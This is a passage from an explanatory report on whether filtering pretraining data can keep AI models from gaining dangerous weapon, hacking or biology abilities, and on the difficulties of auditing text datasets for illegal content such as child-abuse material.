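Some knowledge falls between these cases. If one document says the heron hatched in 2015 and another says it lived for nine years, a model can work out that it died in 2024, even if the developer deleted every document that gives the year of its death.

A commenter on O'Brien's posts objected to *Deep Ignorance*, arguing that a model that knows enough physics and chemistry might work out how to make a weapon without having read any instructions, particularly if the user describes what the weapon should do without naming it. The commenter said the only sure way to prevent this would be to remove the general science or weaken the model's reasoning, and either would make the model much less useful.

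*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data in practice. It notes that language models have been surprisingly able to infer general knowledge from information scattered through their training data. It also questions how well filtering can work where harmful and useful skills overlap, such as in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

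A recent case may support that doubt. The Chinese company Moonshot said it had filtered training data to curb the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. In the discussion under O'Brien's posts, one participant called the results on the company's own tests "pretty weak". If that is right, it is probably because the model got much of its hacking ability from learning to program and solve problems. Moonshot could hardly remove that training from a model it wanted people to use for coding.

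This problem may affect biology to some extent too. AE Studio's introduction to its joint research with Anthropic, *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*, describes dangerous knowledge as tangled up with useful knowledge, since a model can't learn biology without learning something about viruses. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also too weak to show what a strong reasoner could reconstruct. O'Brien and colleagues included some examples of following instructions in the training data, but skipped the separate training stage that usually teaches this. The tests also measured recall of facts, not the ability to solve new problems.

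O'Brien now expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models become more capable. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better on larger models, which seems to contradict this, but both could be right. A larger model learns more from medical text, so removing that text can widen the gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions. The filtered version might still become good enough at reasoning, or at searching for the missing information, to do something dangerous. Developers would therefore need to test filtered models on multi-step reasoning problems as well as factual questions.

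### Auditing text for illegal content

Text datasets can also contain illegal material, such as the written guidance on abusing children that Britain bans, but an auditor would first have to decide which country's law to apply. Fiction adds to the difficulty. Creţu and colleagues note that the legal status of fictional images of minors varies around the world, and the rules for stories may be no more uniform.

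Maini and colleagues propose a "data safety report card" for text datasets. It shows how a sample of the text scores on a scale from 0 to 5, and how often certain phrases from 14 categories of harmful content appear per million tokens. Publishing one with every dataset would help people compare datasets. But much of the harmful text it measures is legal, and counting phrases misses the same content when it is worded differently. The count also includes news reports, court judgments and advice for parents that use the same phrases. As with images, someone would have to review the matches to determine how much of the matched text was illegal.

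Hash matching would probably be less useful for text than for images. It could find exact copies of documents already known to the authorities, but not translations or rewritten versions. A classifier could find more, but it would also tend to flag material from child-protection organisations, which developers have good reason to keep.

The effect of removal probably depends on the kind of text. If an illegal manual contains practical details that a model couldn't work out from other sources, deleting every copy might keep the model from learning them. Deleting sexual stories about minors would probably do much less to prevent a model from writing new ones, because it could combine what it learned about children with what it learned from legal erotica.
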